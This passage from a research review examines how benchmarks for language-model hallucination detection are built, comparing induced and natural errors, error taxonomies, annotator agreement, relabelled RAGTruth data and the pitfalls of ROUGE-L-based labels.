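DRIFT's drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is hard to interpret because switching to new answers both removed the paired answers from the prompt and replaced induced errors with natural ones. Testing HaluEval's own answers one per prompt would separate the two effects. The 0.96 is also uncertain, because the paper reports DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval as 0.96 in its main results, 0.91 in a table of statistical checks and 0.64 in a table of transfer between datasets. Another detector, which compares a response with a deliberately corrupted copy, has an AUROC on HaluEval of 0.54 in the main results and 0.97 in the checks.

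#### RAGTruth and HaluBench as controls

Hussain and Kantarcioglu use RAGTruth and HaluBench as their controls because, they say, models wrote the answers freely. This is true of RAGTruth, but HaluBench also contains induced errors, some of them from HaluEval itself.

The paper's results suggest that HaluBench is closer to HaluEval than to RAGTruth. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval has an AUROC of 0.725 on HaluBench, compared with 0.307 for one trained on RAGTruth. The paper cites the 0.725 as transfer "within the same regime", although it puts HaluEval and HaluBench in different regimes. A figure gives the text-similarity score on HaluBench as about 0.50, as it should be for a clean control, but the main table gives 0.77.

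According to the paper's text, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which would mean that none beats chance by much. But in the main table, a detector that measures how much the model's activations vary over ten responses scored 0.78, and another scored 0.39. The trained probes' weak results may also be due to the set-up. The test used 500 RAGTruth responses, far too few to fit DRIFT's 49,164 input features reliably. The expert labels were for responses by RAGTruth's six original models, so Llama 3.3 was reading text that other models had written.

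DRIFT's results on RAGTruth don't show whether induced errors are a good substitute for natural ones, because its probe can't detect RAGTruth's natural errors even when trained on them. The probe has an AUROC of 0.507 on RAGTruth when trained on the induced errors in HaluEval, and only 0.437 when trained on RAGTruth itself.

PARALLAX is still a useful reminder to compare detectors with very simple baselines. For a fair comparison, the baseline should have exactly the same information as the detector. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also recommends comparing detectors with such baselines, as well as tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, such as RAGTruth.

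### Natural and artificial errors in translation

The comparisons so far change the task along with the origin of the errors. Machine translation offers a cleaner test. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Zhou and colleagues, working in that field, corrupted sentences, had a model rebuild them, and trained detectors on the results because labeled natural examples were scarce. Guerreiro and colleagues objected in 2023 that such errors are fundamentally different from the ones translation systems make.

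Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, tested this with one translation model, Meta's NLLB-200, in 18 language directions. They collected one set of translations from the normal model and another from a weakened version. To weaken it, they multiplied the output of the attention layers that connect the translation to the source sentence by 0.3, so that the model made less use of the source. Annotators labelled both sets under the same rules, counting only content completely unrelated to the source as hallucination, a narrower definition than most. The researchers didn't ask the model to make mistakes, so the artificial errors are closer to elicited errors than to HaluEval's.

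The table shows how often each detector rated the worse of two translations as the more severe hallucination. With two classes, this measure equals AUROC. The two sets contain the same number of errors of each kind, in each translation direction and from each text source.

| Detector | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob (the model's confidence in its translation) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| LaBSE (similarity of meaning) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
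| ALTI (how much the translation draws on the source) | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| LASER (similarity of meaning) | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| COMET-QE (estimated translation quality) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| XNLI (whether each text implies the other) | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ALTI, reversed (how much of the source was used) | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Attn-OT (unusual attention patterns) | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Artificial errors are slightly easier to detect on average, but not for every detector. Scores improve most for the three detectors that examine how the model used the source, which is what the experiment interfered with. An artificial error can carry traces of the method that produced it, and testing on such errors will overstate the performance of a detector that is sensitive to those traces.

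Dale and colleagues conclude that findings from artificial errors are unlikely to transfer to natural ones, but their balanced data on hallucinations are more encouraging. The rank correlation between the two columns (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship) is about 0.95 in the balanced data and about 0.65 in the unbalanced data. Much of the change in order therefore came from differences in severity, language and text source, and less of it from the origin of the errors.

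The results on omissions, where the translation leaves out part of the source, support their conclusion better. Reversed ALTI detected natural omissions best, scoring 0.76, but it scored 0.61 on artificial ones, behind two other detectors.

The natural set has a bias too. Dale and colleagues used several of these detectors, including Seq-Logprob, ALTI and LaBSE, to choose translations likely to contain errors, so natural errors that all of those detectors miss are probably underrepresented.

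### Training on one kind of error and testing on the other

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of induced errors as training data in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*. They trained probes on the internal states of Llama 2 13B for three tasks: summarizing news, replying based on a supplied fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes.

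They had two datasets for each task. In one, Llama wrote the responses and three annotators marked the errors. The other started from human-written responses. For news, they used an existing dataset in which people had edited errors into the summaries. For the other two tasks, they kept the response and changed the source so that the two no longer matched. For example, they might remove "pub" from a restaurant's list of attributes when the description still mentioned a pub.

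The table shows F1 on whole responses. "Guessing" flags responses at random, at a rate chosen to give the best F1.

| Training data → test data | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing → natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Edited → natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural → natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Natural → edited | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Edited → edited | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

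On restaurants, the probe trained on edited data did no better than guessing on natural errors. On dialogue, the corresponding probe scored 0.83, but 70% of the natural responses contain an error, so flagging every response would score about 0.82. The two probes scored 0.95 and 0.99 on edited data, so someone who tested them only there would have expected them to work on natural errors too.

The exception is news summaries, where the probe trained on edited data beat guessing by a wide margin and nearly matched the best existing detector in the comparison, at 0.68. It did so with fewer training examples than the probe trained on natural errors. The errors people wrote into the summaries were perhaps closer to Llama's mistakes than the altered sources were, though one task out of three is weak evidence for that.

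The restaurant data are also the best evidence for the claim that induced errors are easier to detect. The F1 score is 0.90 on natural errors and 0.99 on edited ones, and these scores are close to comparable because the task is the same and the base rates are almost equal, at 54% and 50%.

But the two sets differ in more than their errors. Llama wrote all the natural responses, while people wrote all the edited ones, and Llama's internal states may look different when it processes someone else's text. Editing errors into Llama's own correct responses would have kept the author the same. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the 0.17 on edited news summaries could also come from the different annotation instructions for the two sets.

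With thousands of labelled examples, probes detected natural errors in text based on a source quite well. Probes' poor results in PARALLAX, on 500 RAGTruth responses, are therefore not good evidence that internal states contain no useful signal about such errors.

#### A case of useful transfer

*HalluPeer* (2026) offers more support for using induced errors. It trains detectors on scientific peer reviews with errors inserted by the model Qwen3-32B, then tests one of them on 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024, in which annotators had found 20 genuine errors. The detector flagged all 20, along with 22.1% of the other reviews.

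The detector flagged about 272 of the 1,161 reviews, and about 252 of those were false alarms, so only about 7% of the flagged reviews contained an error. An organiser could still use it to cut the reading to those 272 reviews without missing any of the known errors. With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 83% to 100%. The errors were also made by reviewers, whose mistakes may differ from those of a language model.

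The same detectors lost little accuracy when Mistral and Llama models inserted the errors instead of Qwen, so they had not just learned Qwen's style. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) likewise reports that its detectors transfer to other generators, error patterns and tasks. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that detectors transfer to natural errors, because different models following similar instructions may leave similar traces in the text.

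That paper also shows that induced errors can be hard to detect. Its wrong answers match the style of its right ones more closely than HaluEval's do, and prompted language models did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. But errors that are hard for a prompted model to detect may still differ from natural ones.

### Elicited errors (PsiloQA)

Elicited errors avoid the problem of instructed writing, because the model is trying to answer correctly. The largest test of them as training data is PsiloQA, which Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, built in 14 languages as follows:

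1. GPT-4o receives a Wikipedia passage and writes questions with answers.
2. One of 24 other models answers each question without seeing the passage.
3. GPT-4o compares the answer with the passage and its own reference answer, and marks the words that are wrong.
4. Filters remove subjective questions, questions that make no sense without the passage, refusals and badly formatted labels.

The resulting dataset has 63,792 training examples and 2,897 test examples. GPT-4o's labels cost about $535, while Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for RAGTruth's questions cost about $3,000. On 100 English answers, the overlap between GPT-4o's marks and the combined marks of three annotators was 71%, compared with 77% between pairs of annotators. Overlap is the number of characters that both mark, divided by the number that either marks.

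Withholding the passage induces errors in about 80% of answers, leaving only about 14,000 without any. The test set therefore can't be used to estimate how often models make errors naturally.

Rykov and colleagues then trained two versions of the same small model, mmBERT, one on PsiloQA's English examples and one on RAGTruth's questions, and tested both on three other datasets of model outputs. The scores are the percentage overlap with the marked errors.

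| Test data | Trained on RAGTruth (natural) | Trained on PsiloQA (elicited) | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FavaBench | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| HalluEntity (biographies) | 28.1 | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| Mu-SHROOM, English | 40.3 | 58.5 | 55.9 |

Elicited errors were at least as useful as natural ones here, apart from a negligible difference on FavaBench. But PsiloQA was larger, with nearly 23,000 English examples against about 5,000, and Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the result.

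The big gain on Mu-SHROOM probably also arises because PsiloQA's answers come from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, so the detector had already seen how those models write and go wrong. The kind of failure matters too. RAGTruth's errors occur when a model has the right passage and departs from it, while a model answering without a passage or writing a biography unaided makes errors of memory. The comparison doesn't include a test on RAGTruth, which would show whether the advantage reverses when the model has a document. As it stands, the comparison suggests that training errors should arise in the same way as the errors the detector will face, and this may matter more than whether someone arranged the conditions that produced them.

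### What induced errors are good for

Training detectors is the best-supported use of induced errors, though the evidence is mixed. Detectors trained on them were useful for peer reviews and news summaries but nearly useless for dialogue and restaurant descriptions. Scores on edited data did not distinguish the successes from the failures, so anyone who trains on induced errors needs some natural errors for testing. A few hundred responses are enough for a first check. With 300 responses, 20% of which contain errors, the recall estimate would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to expose a detector that has learned only the style of the training data. Developers should also use natural examples to set the detector's threshold, since the error rate in use will rarely match the one the builders chose for the edited data.

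Induced errors are also reasonable for testing detectors on rare types of error. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) compares them to the artificial cases that software developers routinely write to cover situations that seldom arise, and adds that a new system may have produced too few natural errors to work with. As in software testing, a failure is more informative than a pass. If a detector misses altered dosages planted in medical summaries, that is a reason not to rely on it for dosages. Catching them is much weaker evidence that it will catch the dosages a model gets wrong by itself. Belikova and Rykov similarly recommend synthetic benchmarks for targeted coverage, but warn that results on them may not carry over to natural errors.

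Ranking detectors is the hardest use of artificial errors to justify. SelfCheckGPT with Claude has an AUROC 0.09 higher than the Claude judge's on HaluEval, but 0.24 lower on RAGTruth. Across the six detectors that Chen and colleagues tested, the ranking on HaluEval has a correlation of about −0.14 with the ranking on RAGTruth and 0.14 with the ranking on TRIVIA+. Natural errors don't guarantee a stable ranking either, since the correlation between RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ is only about 0.37. Six detectors are also too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The translation results suggest that artificial errors can be used to rank detectors fairly well when the task, the languages and the severity of the errors all match those of the natural errors. Even then, the ranking should exclude detectors that were trained on the same kind of artificial error or that measure the property the benchmark's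 builders altered to create the errors.

Belikova and Rykov call for controlled tests of how detectors respond to differences in how data are built. For induced errors, such a test could start with one model's ordinary answers to one set of questions. Researchers would edit errors into some of the correct answers, match these errors to the natural ones in length, type and frequency, and have annotators label all the answers without knowing which had been edited. They could then attribute any remaining difference in detectors' scores to the origin of the errors.

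## Which errors, subjects and models the benchmarks leave out

Even a benchmark made entirely of natural errors tests only the kinds of error it contains. Most of the benchmarks described so far consist of short English texts written by models released between 2022 and 2024. Several also label a text as wrong without recording the kind of mistake.

### Error categories that only roughly match

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by what their labels distinguish. Some labels record only whether, or how badly, a text is wrong. Others record how the text relates to the evidence, and a third group uses categories designed for a particular task. Their comparison includes datasets from outside the main benchmarks. FRANK and TofuEval label errors in summaries, and DiaHalu covers multi-turn conversations. The comparison also includes *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which people annotated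 summaries by ten models.

The table builds on that comparison and adds TRIVIA+ and AuthenHallu. Each cell gives the benchmark's own name for the category, and a dash means no category clearly matches.

| Benchmark | Contradiction | Unsupported addition | Wrong entity or relation | Reasoning error | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio GPT-3, PHD, HELM, HaluEval | – | – | – | – | – |
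| RAGTruth | conflict | baseless information | – | – | – |
| ANAH | contradictory | unverifiable | – | – | – |
| TRIVIA+ | contradicted | not mentioned | – | – | – |
| FaithBench | intrinsic | extrinsic | – | – | – |
| FavaBench | contradictory | invented, unverifiable | entity, relation | – | – |
| FRANK | – | out of article | entity, predicate, circumstance | discourse link | – |
| TofuEval | contradiction | extrinsic information | mis-referencing | reasoning error | – |
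| FELM | – | – | – | reasoning | irrelevant |
| DiaHalu | – | – | – | reasoning error | irrelevance |
| AuthenHallu | conflict with fact or context | – | – | – | conflict with input |

Categories in the same column do not cover the same errors. Suppose a chemist taught at Leeds according to a source, but at Leicester according to a summary of it. This is a conflict under RAGTruth's rules, but FavaBench has a separate category for wrong entities, so its "contradictory" category must be narrower than RAGTruth's "conflict". In FELM, the same mistake would be a knowledge error, a category broad enough to fit any of the first three columns.

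Benchmarks also differ in how they label true statements that the source does not mention. If a summary adds one, RAGTruth labels it baseless. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues label it "benign", meaning a clear hallucination that a reader would accept, and reserve "extrinsic" for additions that are not factual. A detector's recall on RAGTruth's baseless spans is therefore not comparable with its recall on FaithBench's extrinsic ones.

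### What a yes-or-no label hides

Suppose a benchmark has 200 sentences, 100 of them false. Of the false ones, 60 contain a wrong name and 40 draw a conclusion that does not follow. Two detectors each flag 80 sentences:

| Detector | Wrong names found | Bad inferences found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 of 60 | 3 of 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
| B | 30 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 20 | 0.67 |

If annotators label errors only as "false", the two detectors look equally good. On texts with 20 wrong names and 80 bad inferences, detector A would find 25 errors and detector B would find 70, if each found the same share of each kind of error as before. With the same number of false alarms as before, their F1 scores would be 0.34 and 0.74. Annotators could reveal this difference by adding a category to each false sentence, without rechecking the correct ones.

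Detectors' accuracy varies by type of error. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more than 90% accurate on wrong entities in question answering, but generally 70% to 85% accurate on wrong relations. Errors affecting whole sentences were also harder to detect than wrong entities, particularly in summaries of dialogue.

The type of error can also change which kind of detector works. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses questions about scientists that models get wrong even though they can answer the underlying facts one at a time. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.58 and the probe SAPLMA had 0.66, while a detector that could read the scientists' full profiles reached 0.987. The paper cautions that the comparison is not like for like, since the other detectors did not have the profiles, but the result does show that these errors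 are easy to find with the right information.

According to *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), when a model has settled on a wrong association, comparing samples works poorly and outside evidence works best. When the model is undecided, methods based on uncertainty or internal states work better. The mix of these errors in a benchmark could therefore determine which detector ranks first, but yes-or-no labels do not distinguish between them.

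### Narrow subjects, languages and lengths

Much of the benchmarks' subject matter comes from encyclopedias, including the topics in WikiBio GPT-3, PHD, HELM and ANAH and in HaluEval's questions. Specialist subjects get much less coverage. For example, only 4% of TRIVIA+'s answers are about medicine.

Adding subjects to a benchmark does not help much if models make few errors in some of them. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) put 50 questions from each of three domains to four small models, and the hallucination rate varied 37-fold between domains. Each domain has 200 answers, so the one with the lowest rate can contain at most five hallucinations, which is far too few to compare detectors.

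Most of the benchmarks cover only English. ANAH and LongNovel add Chinese, while PsiloQA and Mu-SHROOM each cover 14 languages. On *Halluverse-M^3*, detection was most accurate in English, followed by Arabic and Turkish, and least accurate in Hindi. A detector's English score probably overstates how well it would work in many other languages.

*SHAM-Bench* is the widest collection of human-marked spans. It combines six datasets, and its texts are short. "Zhou" is a 2021 dataset of summaries and translations.

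| Task | Dataset | Responses | Average words | Words hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Zhou | 1,995 | 21 | 47% |
| Summaries | RAGTruth | 900 | 124 | 3% |
| Summaries | FaithBench | 745 | 101 | 15% |
| Questions with a document | RAGTruth | 875 | 132 | 4% |
| Data-to-text writing | RAGTruth | 900 | 182 | 4% |
| Translation | Zhou | 479 | 28 | 14% |
| Open questions | FavaBench | 261 | 278 | 14% |
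| Open questions | Mu-SHROOM | 154 | 46 | 33% |
| Biographies | HalluEntity | 152 | 182 | 23% |

More than half of the collection is summaries, and it has no section on code or mathematics. Even the longest responses average under 300 words.

The paper's main finding is that trained detectors do well on data like their training data and badly elsewhere, while a prompted model performs more consistently. GPT-5-mini, prompted to reason first, had the highest average F1 on sentences (0.69), with scores ranging from 0.61 to 0.78 across the six tasks. LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth, had scores ranging from 0.84 on questions with a document to 0.34 on biographies.

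Some of that swing comes from how often a detector flags anything. The paper averages F1 over responses and appears to give full marks for leaving an error-free response unflagged. About 82% of RAGTruth's test answers to questions are error-free, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.82 on them, well above GPT-5-mini's 0.61. The same detector would score poorly on Zhou's summaries, because 91% of them contain an error. This explanation fits the paper's own finding that the detector trained on RAGTruth's summaries flags too little on other datasets, because errors are rare in its training data, while the one trained on PsiloQA flags too much.

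GPT-5-mini's flags overlapped 75% of the 10,066 marked spans. The paper also used another model, GPT-5.4, to sort the 2,524 missed spans, and this sorting attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. Overgeneralisation accounted for 14%, unsupported details for 11% and misattribution for 7%. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, and a model from the same family as the detector may be biased towards the detector's judgements. If the sorting is right, about one in six of all the marked spans is not an error.

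### OpenHalDet: rankings that change with task and model

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including ones for code, tool use and multilingual reading. They took the questions from existing datasets, had four open models write new answers, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer. The RAGTruth part therefore uses RAGTruth's inputs but none of its human labels.

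The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC on each task for two of the models. PRISM is a probe. Li and colleagues trained PRISM, SAPLMA and MIND on their own labels. EigenScore measures how much a model's internal states vary across several answers, and self-evaluation asks the model whether its answer is right.

| Task | Best on Llama 3.1 8B | Best on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PRISM (0.82) | SAPLMA (0.81) |
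| Retrieval-augmented generation | PRISM (0.80) | MIND (0.79) |
| Summaries | PRISM (0.68) | MIND (0.67) |
| Mathematics | MIND (0.84) | Self-evaluation (0.77) |
| Science | PRISM (0.81) | MIND (0.79) |
| Code | EigenScore (0.72) | Self-evaluation (0.65) |
| Tool use | SAPLMA (0.93) | SAPLMA (0.90) |
| Multilingual reading | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore (0.74) | MIND (0.72) |

The same detector wins with both Llama and Qwen only on tool use. Some reversals are large, as on retrieval-augmented generation, where PRISM beats MIND by 0.80 to 0.65 with Llama but loses by 0.60 to 0.79 with Qwen. Changing the task can affect the ranking as much as changing the model. With Llama, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT beats the BERTScore version by 0.81 to 0.73 on mathematics but loses by 0.53 to 0.74 on science.

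Smaller differences in score may be noise. The test set for HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, has only 33 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for SelfCheckGPT with NLI on it runs from 0.31 to 0.76. On test sets of 140 to 200 answers, the intervals mostly extend 5 to 12 points either side of the score. Gaps of 15 or 20 points are probably real, but a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that the top method is better.

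The scores also make weak detectors look better than they are. Li and colleagues use the full test set to decide whether high or low scores from a detector indicate errors, and none of the AUROCs in their main results is below 0.5. A detector that rates correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones would get credit as if someone had known in advance to reverse its scores. Cherif found that three of six detectors rated answers from small models backwards in this way.

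Greater access to the model did not guarantee better results. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC was 0.66 for each of three groups of detectors: those that use only text, those that use word probabilities and those that use internal states. More computing time did not guarantee much better results either. Over four datasets, the model's own word probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.77 and took 4.5 seconds per 100 answers, while SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore gave 0.79 and took 444 seconds.

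Because the benchmark covers so many tasks, each label applies to a whole answer. Li and colleagues argue that smaller units are hard to define consistently across summaries, programs and tool calls. This is reasonable, since a program has no sentences and one wrong line can break all of it. But it means the rankings don't show which detector can find the false sentence in a mostly correct summary. *SHAM-Bench* keeps the finer labels but leaves out code and tool use, so the two benchmarks complement each other.

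### Most of the text comes from older models

WikiBio GPT-3, PHD, HaluEval, FELM, RAGTruth and AuthenHallu all rely on models from 2023 or earlier. *SHAM-Bench* (October 2026) describes its responses as coming from modern language models, but 38% come from summarisation and translation systems that predate such models, and another 41% come from RAGTruth. *SHAM-Bench* acknowledges that the oldest systems make significantly different errors from current models but does not measure the difference.

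Bao and colleagues argue that if models hallucinate differently, a benchmark with a few old models captures only some kinds of hallucination. They therefore built FaithBench from summaries of the same passages by ten models from eight families. At least two annotators marked suspect spans as unwanted, benign or questionable. The annotators often disagreed before discussion, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as low as 0 in some first rounds. After discussion, it reached 0.68 for separating unwanted hallucinations from benign or consistent text.

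The models differed in the kind of error they made. Benign additions were the most serious error in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, but in only 8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Claude therefore ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, and joint seventh when all kinds did. However, the percentages imply about 61 summaries per model, so these figures represent 13 summaries for Claude and 5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

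GPT-4 Turbo had the best balanced accuracy on FaithBench, at 58%, and most detectors were close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries made five popular detectors disagree, which alone would pull those five towards 50%. Detectors not used in the selection also did badly, but they may share the same weaknesses. The results therefore don't show that detectors fail on newer models in general.

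Later scores are much higher. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) used its own judging prompt and reports a balanced accuracy of 84% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. GPT-4o reached 79.5% with the same prompt, compared with 56% in the original test, so most of the improvement probably comes from the prompt or other changes to the test, not from the newer model.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested four models on three sets of factual questions and distinguished between errors that a model repeats and errors that vary between attempts. The share of repeated errors differed between models, and the same question could produce a repeated error in one model and a varying error in another. Repeated errors were harder to detect.

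These results show that models err differently, but not that age is the reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the oldest models in FaithBench and had the second-lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations. A direct test would give the same prompts to models from 2023 and 2026, have the same annotators label the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the kinds of error as well as the rates. Until someone runs such a test, a detector's score on RAGTruth may overstate or understate its performance on a current model.

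### Labels that go out of date

Belikova and Rykov define factuality relative to the state of the world at a given time. A factuality label therefore applies as of a particular date, even if the dataset does not record it. A sentence from 2023 that calls Rishi Sunak Britain's prime minister was correct then and has been false since July 2024. Conversely, an annotator in early 2022 would have marked a model's claim that Lionel Messi had won the World Cup as an error, but Messi won it that December.

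Outdated labels penalise detectors that have the most current information. A judge that searches the web today would flag the sentence about Sunak and be marked wrong, while a model whose knowledge stops in 2023 would be marked correct. The problem is worst for claims about living people, records and anything described as current. Labels on birth dates and battles are less likely to go out of date, and faithfulness labels stay valid as long as the benchmark keeps the source document.

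FavaBench, HalluEntity and Mu-SHROOM contain answers that models wrote without a document, so *SHAM-Bench* uses GPT-5 to retrieve evidence for each answer. That evidence may be newer than the labels. Where the two disagree, a detector that correctly follows the evidence is marked wrong. Recording the date of each label and saving a copy of the evidence would prevent this and take almost no effort. FELM's saved links solve the problem only partly, because web pages also change.

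### Long reports, citations and agents

An increasing amount of model output takes the form of long reports, which a research agent writes after planning, searching and reading for several minutes. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, studied six such agents on 100 tasks, and describe failures that the usual labels cannot record:

- In a misattribution, the cited page does not support the claim, although another page that the agent retrieved may do so. A benchmark that supplies one source per answer cannot distinguish this from a fabrication.
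- An agent may ignore part of the request, such as a restriction to full-time jobs, or overlook the best evidence it found. Every sentence in the report can then be true and supported.
- An early error may lead the agent to plan later steps around something false.

The agents fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims and misattributed 7% to 21%. Less than 2% of all planned steps were built on earlier errors, although one such step could still ruin a report. All these rates are for deliberately difficult tasks, most of which Zhan and colleagues chose because two other agents had done badly on them.

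Zhan and colleagues' benchmark tests agents, so it does not show which detector would catch these failures. Its scoring software is itself a detector, and the software's claim checker was 95% accurate on FEVER and 87% on SciFact-Open, but both are fact-checking sets and contain no agent reports. The 20 complete research runs that two annotators labelled independently, with a kappa of 0.83, are more useful for detection. Zhan and colleagues used these labels to improve their own software, so the labels are not a fair test of it, but they could be used to test other detectors.

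Several benchmarks from 2026 fill part of the gap. TRIVIA+ and LongNovel have long source documents, but the texts to check are answers and summaries. OpenHalDet includes tool use, but Li and colleagues say it does not cover very long contexts or fully interactive agents. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) extends span-level detection to code and tool output. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also tests on code, using labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its detector was trained only on mathematics answers by GPT-4o-mini, and the paper concludes that training needs to cover a wider range of errors.

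Human labels for whole reports remain scarce because labeling them takes so much work. The 20 research runs contained about 8,800 separate claims, planned steps and parts of requests, or roughly 440 per run. Chen and colleagues also warn that even the most careful annotator can miss a subtle error in a long text, so a benchmark of long reports would need more annotators per item and more time from each.

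## How labels and scoring rules change the results

Annotators also miss errors in texts much shorter than a research report, and two annotators can miss the same error. Agreement figures measure how consistently people labelled a benchmark, so labels with high agreement can still be wrong or incomplete.

### Annotator agreement and missed errors

The table compares the benchmarks' agreement figures, corrected for chance.

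| Benchmark | Agreement | What annotators judged |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, human-labelled part | 0.81 | Whole responses |
| RAGTruth | about 0.8 (estimated) | Whole responses |
| PHD | 0.77 | Whole passages |
| WikiBio GPT-3 | 0.75 | Sentences, any error or none |
| FELM | about 0.70 (estimated) | Segments |
| FaithBench | 0.68, after discussion | Unwanted hallucinations against the rest |
| AuthenHallu | 0.59 | Responses in half of the conversations |
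| TRIVIA+ | 0.46 | Items with three votes |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because kappa depends on how common errors are and FaithBench's annotators had already discussed their disagreements. HELM dropped the sentences on which annotators disagreed, and ANAH did not report how often independent annotators agreed.

RAGTruth is near the top of the table, yet later checks found many errors that its annotators had missed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe two revisions of its test set. In RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 answers and summaries, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. RAGTruth-Enhance, which Yu and colleagues made themselves, covers 2,675 responses from all three tasks:

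1. A language model judged each response, and its judgment differed from the original label on 1,546 of them (58%).
2. Two of the researchers independently reviewed those responses and discussed any disagreement.
3. The other responses kept their labels. In a random check of 70, more than 98% were right.

The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the old ones. If this ratio also applies to whole responses, the share of responses with an error rises from about 35% to 59%.

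Missing labels lower the scores of good detectors. Suppose a detector agrees perfectly with the new labels, and that these include all the responses originally marked as hallucinated. The new labels mark 1.68 times as many responses as hallucinated, so against the old labels the detector would have a recall of 1, a precision of 1/1.68, or 0.60, and an F1 of about 0.75. The Llama 2 13B that Niu and colleagues trained had an F1 of 0.79 on the old labels. Part of its lead over prompted judges may therefore come from learning which errors the annotators tended to overlook. LettuceDetect was also trained on RAGTruth's original labels, and its results fit this explanation. On RAGTruth++, 92% of the responses it flags contain an error, but it flags only 23% of the responses that contain errors.

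The new labels have weaknesses too. People reviewed only the responses on which the model disagreed with the old label, so errors that both the model and the original annotators missed mostly remain. Yu and colleagues also used the labels to test their own detector, which relies on a language model. The detector had an F1 of 0.85 on RAGTruth-Enhance. The best of the four other detectors had 0.72, slightly below the score of about 0.74 that would come from flagging every response.

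Prompted judges report even more errors. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three models judge 176 RAGTruth responses that the original annotators had marked as clean. Qwen labeled 74% of them hallucinatory, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%. The researchers say they cannot tell whether their system's edits to these responses removed unsupported content or damaged sound answers. The re-annotation raised the estimated share of responses with errors from 35% to 59%, which implies that roughly 37% of the responses first marked clean contained an error. If that share holds for these 176, the original annotators missed errors in many of them, but the judges also flagged many sound responses.

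Annotators can also mark too much, as the sorting of missed spans in *SHAM-Bench* suggested.

### Keeping every vote (SHROOM and Mu-SHROOM)

Most benchmarks publish one final label per item, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a unanimous one. SHROOM, which Mickus and colleagues released in 2024, and its multilingual successor Mu-SHROOM also publish each annotator's judgments. In SHROOM, five annotators judged each output. In Mu-SHROOM, annotators marked spans, and the English test set has about eleven sets of spans per answer.

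The split in annotators' votes indicates how reliable each label is. If 60% of all possible annotators would call an output hallucinated, a new panel of five would reach the opposite majority about 32% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if 90% would. Both benchmarks collect probabilities as well as verdicts from detectors, and measure whether those probabilities rise with the share of annotators who saw an error. A detector can therefore score well by giving intermediate probabilities to outputs that divide annotators.

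Researchers can also use the votes to score an annotator as if that person were a detector. Belikova and Rykov compared the spans each of Mu-SHROOM's English annotators marked with the text that most of the others marked. The average character-level F1 was 0.65. A detector with that score would be about as good as a typical annotator, though it might seem to have failed if judged against a perfect score of 1.

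### Labels based on word overlap

Many tests of hallucination detectors label answers automatically, without human annotators. Researchers have a model answer questions from an existing dataset and compare each answer with the reference answer, often using ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then combines the fraction of each text that the sequence makes up into an F1 score. Researchers commonly label an answer as hallucinated if its score is below 0.3.

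The rule penalises correct answers for being long. If the reference is a single word and an answer of $n$ words contains it once, the score is:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{1}{n} \cdot 1}{\frac{1}{n} + 1} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

Labeling an answer a hallucination when its word-overlap F1 score against the reference is below 0.3 can produce wrong labels. If the reference is just "Canberra", the correct answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would count as a hallucination, because only one of its six words matches and the score is 0.29. "King George V" would count as correct when the reference is "King George VI", because two of the three words match and the score is 0.67.

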